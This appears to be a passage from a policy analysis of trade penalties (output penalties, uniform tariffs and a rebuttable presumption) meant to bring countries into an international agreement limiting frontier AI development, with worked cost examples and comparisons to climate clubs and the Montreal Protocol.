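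*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes refusing a treaty as a gamble in which a country may win the AI race, lose it, or share in a catastrophe caused by the race. Suppose the treaty is worth 1 to a country, winning is worth 2, and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing. The leading country has an 80 percent chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent, staying out is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.96, so it joins without any penalty. At 35 percent, staying out is worth 1.04, and a small penalty is enough. At 10 percent, staying out is worth 1.44, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.44, almost half the treaty's value to the country.

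On these figures, a trade penalty changes the decision only of a government that is already close to joining. What that government believes about the danger matters more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms race under a shared risk of disaster. They keep racing if the risk is low but not if it is high, and restraint is harder to maintain when they can hide their capabilities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that once leaders understand how dangerous a race to superintelligence is for everyone, the prospect of conflict may be enough to enforce restraint. That would make both kinds of tariff unnecessary, but it assumes that leaders agree about the danger.

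*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that the incentive to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading country and the next. A country far behind has little chance of winning and probably more to lose from tariffs, so penalties should work best on the countries whose training matters least. For the leader, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests concessions from the second-place country, which would make joining more attractive rather than making staying out less attractive.

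### What the narrower penalty can do

Although it is small, an output penalty has some advantages over both a uniform tariff and a chip penalty. A chip penalty loses its force once a country can make its own chips. Catalini and colleagues expect all such controls on inputs to be temporary, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model requires. An output penalty could still affect a country with its own chip factories if it wants to sell goods such as cars abroad. The same is true of a country that downloaded a model's weights and never trained anything itself.

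A penalty on a model's products also applies wherever the developer trained the model, provided that someone can identify those products. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* names two main threats to such an agreement: countries outside it, and secret state-backed projects inside it. A tariff on non-members does nothing about a secret project in a member country. Barrett likewise points out that trade restrictions have to cover members that break the rules, or governments will join just to escape the penalty.

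A uniform tariff also raises a question of fairness, since in the example it takes $40 billion from the $400 billion of exports that producers made without an outside-trained model. Barrett accepts that a penalty meant to recruit countries "can be blunt by design", but warns that using one to enforce an unfair agreement would lack legitimacy and might only start a trade war. An exporter that can escape the penalty by changing models has less reason to demand retaliation.

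American officials have already considered general sanctions for AI. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI plan seeks to boost exports, strengthen export controls*, the American AI plan lists "secondary tariffs" among the tools for bringing other countries into line on export controls. These tariffs would apply regardless of how a country's firms made their goods.

### Who pays inside and outside the agreement

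Members pay for an output penalty even when it raises little revenue. If attestations and audits cost 0.5 percent of all $500 billion in imports, they come to $2.5 billion a year, half as much as the duty. Exporters that never used an outside-trained model account for $2 billion of that. Unlike the duty, which moves money from buyers and sellers to a treasury, the paperwork uses up people's time.

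Members' own firms would also have to give up outside-trained models, because trade law is much stricter about rules that apply only to foreigners. Those firms would then compete in third countries against firms that still used the models. With a carbon tax, governments can in principle offset this disadvantage by refunding the tax to exporters at the border, but nobody could calculate the refund for a model a company was not allowed to use. Consumers might wait longer for a drug or pay more for a car.

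The protection that makes the penalty credible also makes it easy to abuse. A carmaker that lobbies for a broad definition of "used" can say it is worried about safety, and customs officers have no simple measurement to contradict it. Nordhaus, whose tariff leaves less room for such arguments, still warned that tying a treaty to the trading system endangers the gains from decades of negotiations against protectionism. He thought governments should do it only if the benefits were clear and worth the danger.

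Small exporters in poor countries would have the most trouble with the paperwork. A $20,000 audit equals 0.1 percent of sales for a factory that exports $20 million of shirts, but 10 percent for a workshop that exports $200,000. The workshop may well have used no AI and still be unable to prove it. A uniform tariff would remove the need for an audit, but the workshop would have to pay the tariff even if it had used no AI.

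Nordhaus would exempt poor countries from his club's obligations until they reached middle income. The same exemption here would protect the workshop, but it would also let richer non-members relabel their goods in exempt countries. Members could pay for the audits instead. According to Barrett, governments had contributed $2.27 billion to the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries by July 2007. *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments* treats such transfers as the price of keeping countries in a club whose rules would otherwise reduce their gains from trade. AI agreements could also offer other benefits, such as the shared research laboratory included in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals.

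Supply chains might also divide. ITIF (2021), a think tank critical of carbon border taxes, predicted that such taxes would create clean and dirty industrial blocs and disrupt supply chains. An AI penalty would make such a division easy, because a carmaker could run one design office on permitted models for customers in member countries and another on any model it liked for everyone else, without moving a factory. ITIF preferred to reward cooperative countries with easier trade. Barrett and Dannenberg consider such rewards less controversial but weaker, because tariffs are already so low that members have little left to cut.

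### A presumption that exporters can rebut

Members could compromise by borrowing the presumption in the American forced-labor law. They would treat everything from a non-member as made with an outside-trained model, charge the duty on all of it, and exempt any exporter that proved otherwise.

In the same $500 billion example, suppose three quarters of the compliant exporters, by value, can prove they did not use the model. That exempts $300 billion of goods, but the duty still applies to the other $100 billion of compliant goods. If half of the exporters that did use the model avoid the duty with false evidence, it applies to $150 billion of goods in total.

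| Design, at a 10 percent rate | Exports charged | Duty | Part charged on goods made without the model | Equivalent uniform tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output penalty on detected goods | $50 billion | $5 billion | None, ignoring false alarms | 1% |
| Presumption that exporters can rebut | $150 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion | 3% |
| Uniform tariff | $500 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion | 10% |

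The presumption costs the non-member three times as much as the output penalty, but compliant exporters pay two thirds of the money. The result depends almost entirely on the standard of proof. If every compliant exporter could meet it and half the others still cheated, the duty would fall back to $5 billion. If nobody could meet it, every exporter would pay, as under a uniform tariff.

Partial success would still help customs inspectors decide where to look, because goods made with the model are 20 percent of all exports but 33 percent of those still subject to the duty. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour mention a similar idea for carbon, in which voluntary certificates encourage cleaner firms to disclose their emissions. They could not estimate the effect because the data they needed on individual firms around the world do not exist.

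Trade law favors letting exporters prove their case, as the shrimp dispute showed. But exempting those who succeed weakens the pressure on their governments to join. Nordhaus wanted his tariff to be "in or out" so that countries would consider only those two choices, and he expected proportionate tariffs to produce different outcomes. Under a presumption that exporters can rebut, a non-member's largest companies would probably hire auditors, win exemptions and stop asking their government to join. The firms still paying the penalty would be small ones with less influence.

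The certificate for countries that Trager and colleagues propose leaves each country only the choice of being "in or out". South Korea may have joined the Montreal Protocol because its exporters feared a ban that would have covered them all. Members that mainly wanted more countries to join could therefore charge non-members a uniform tariff of 3 percent. The tariff would cost the non-member the same $15 billion as the presumption and require no evidence about AI, but an exporter that had never used an outside-trained model could not avoid it.
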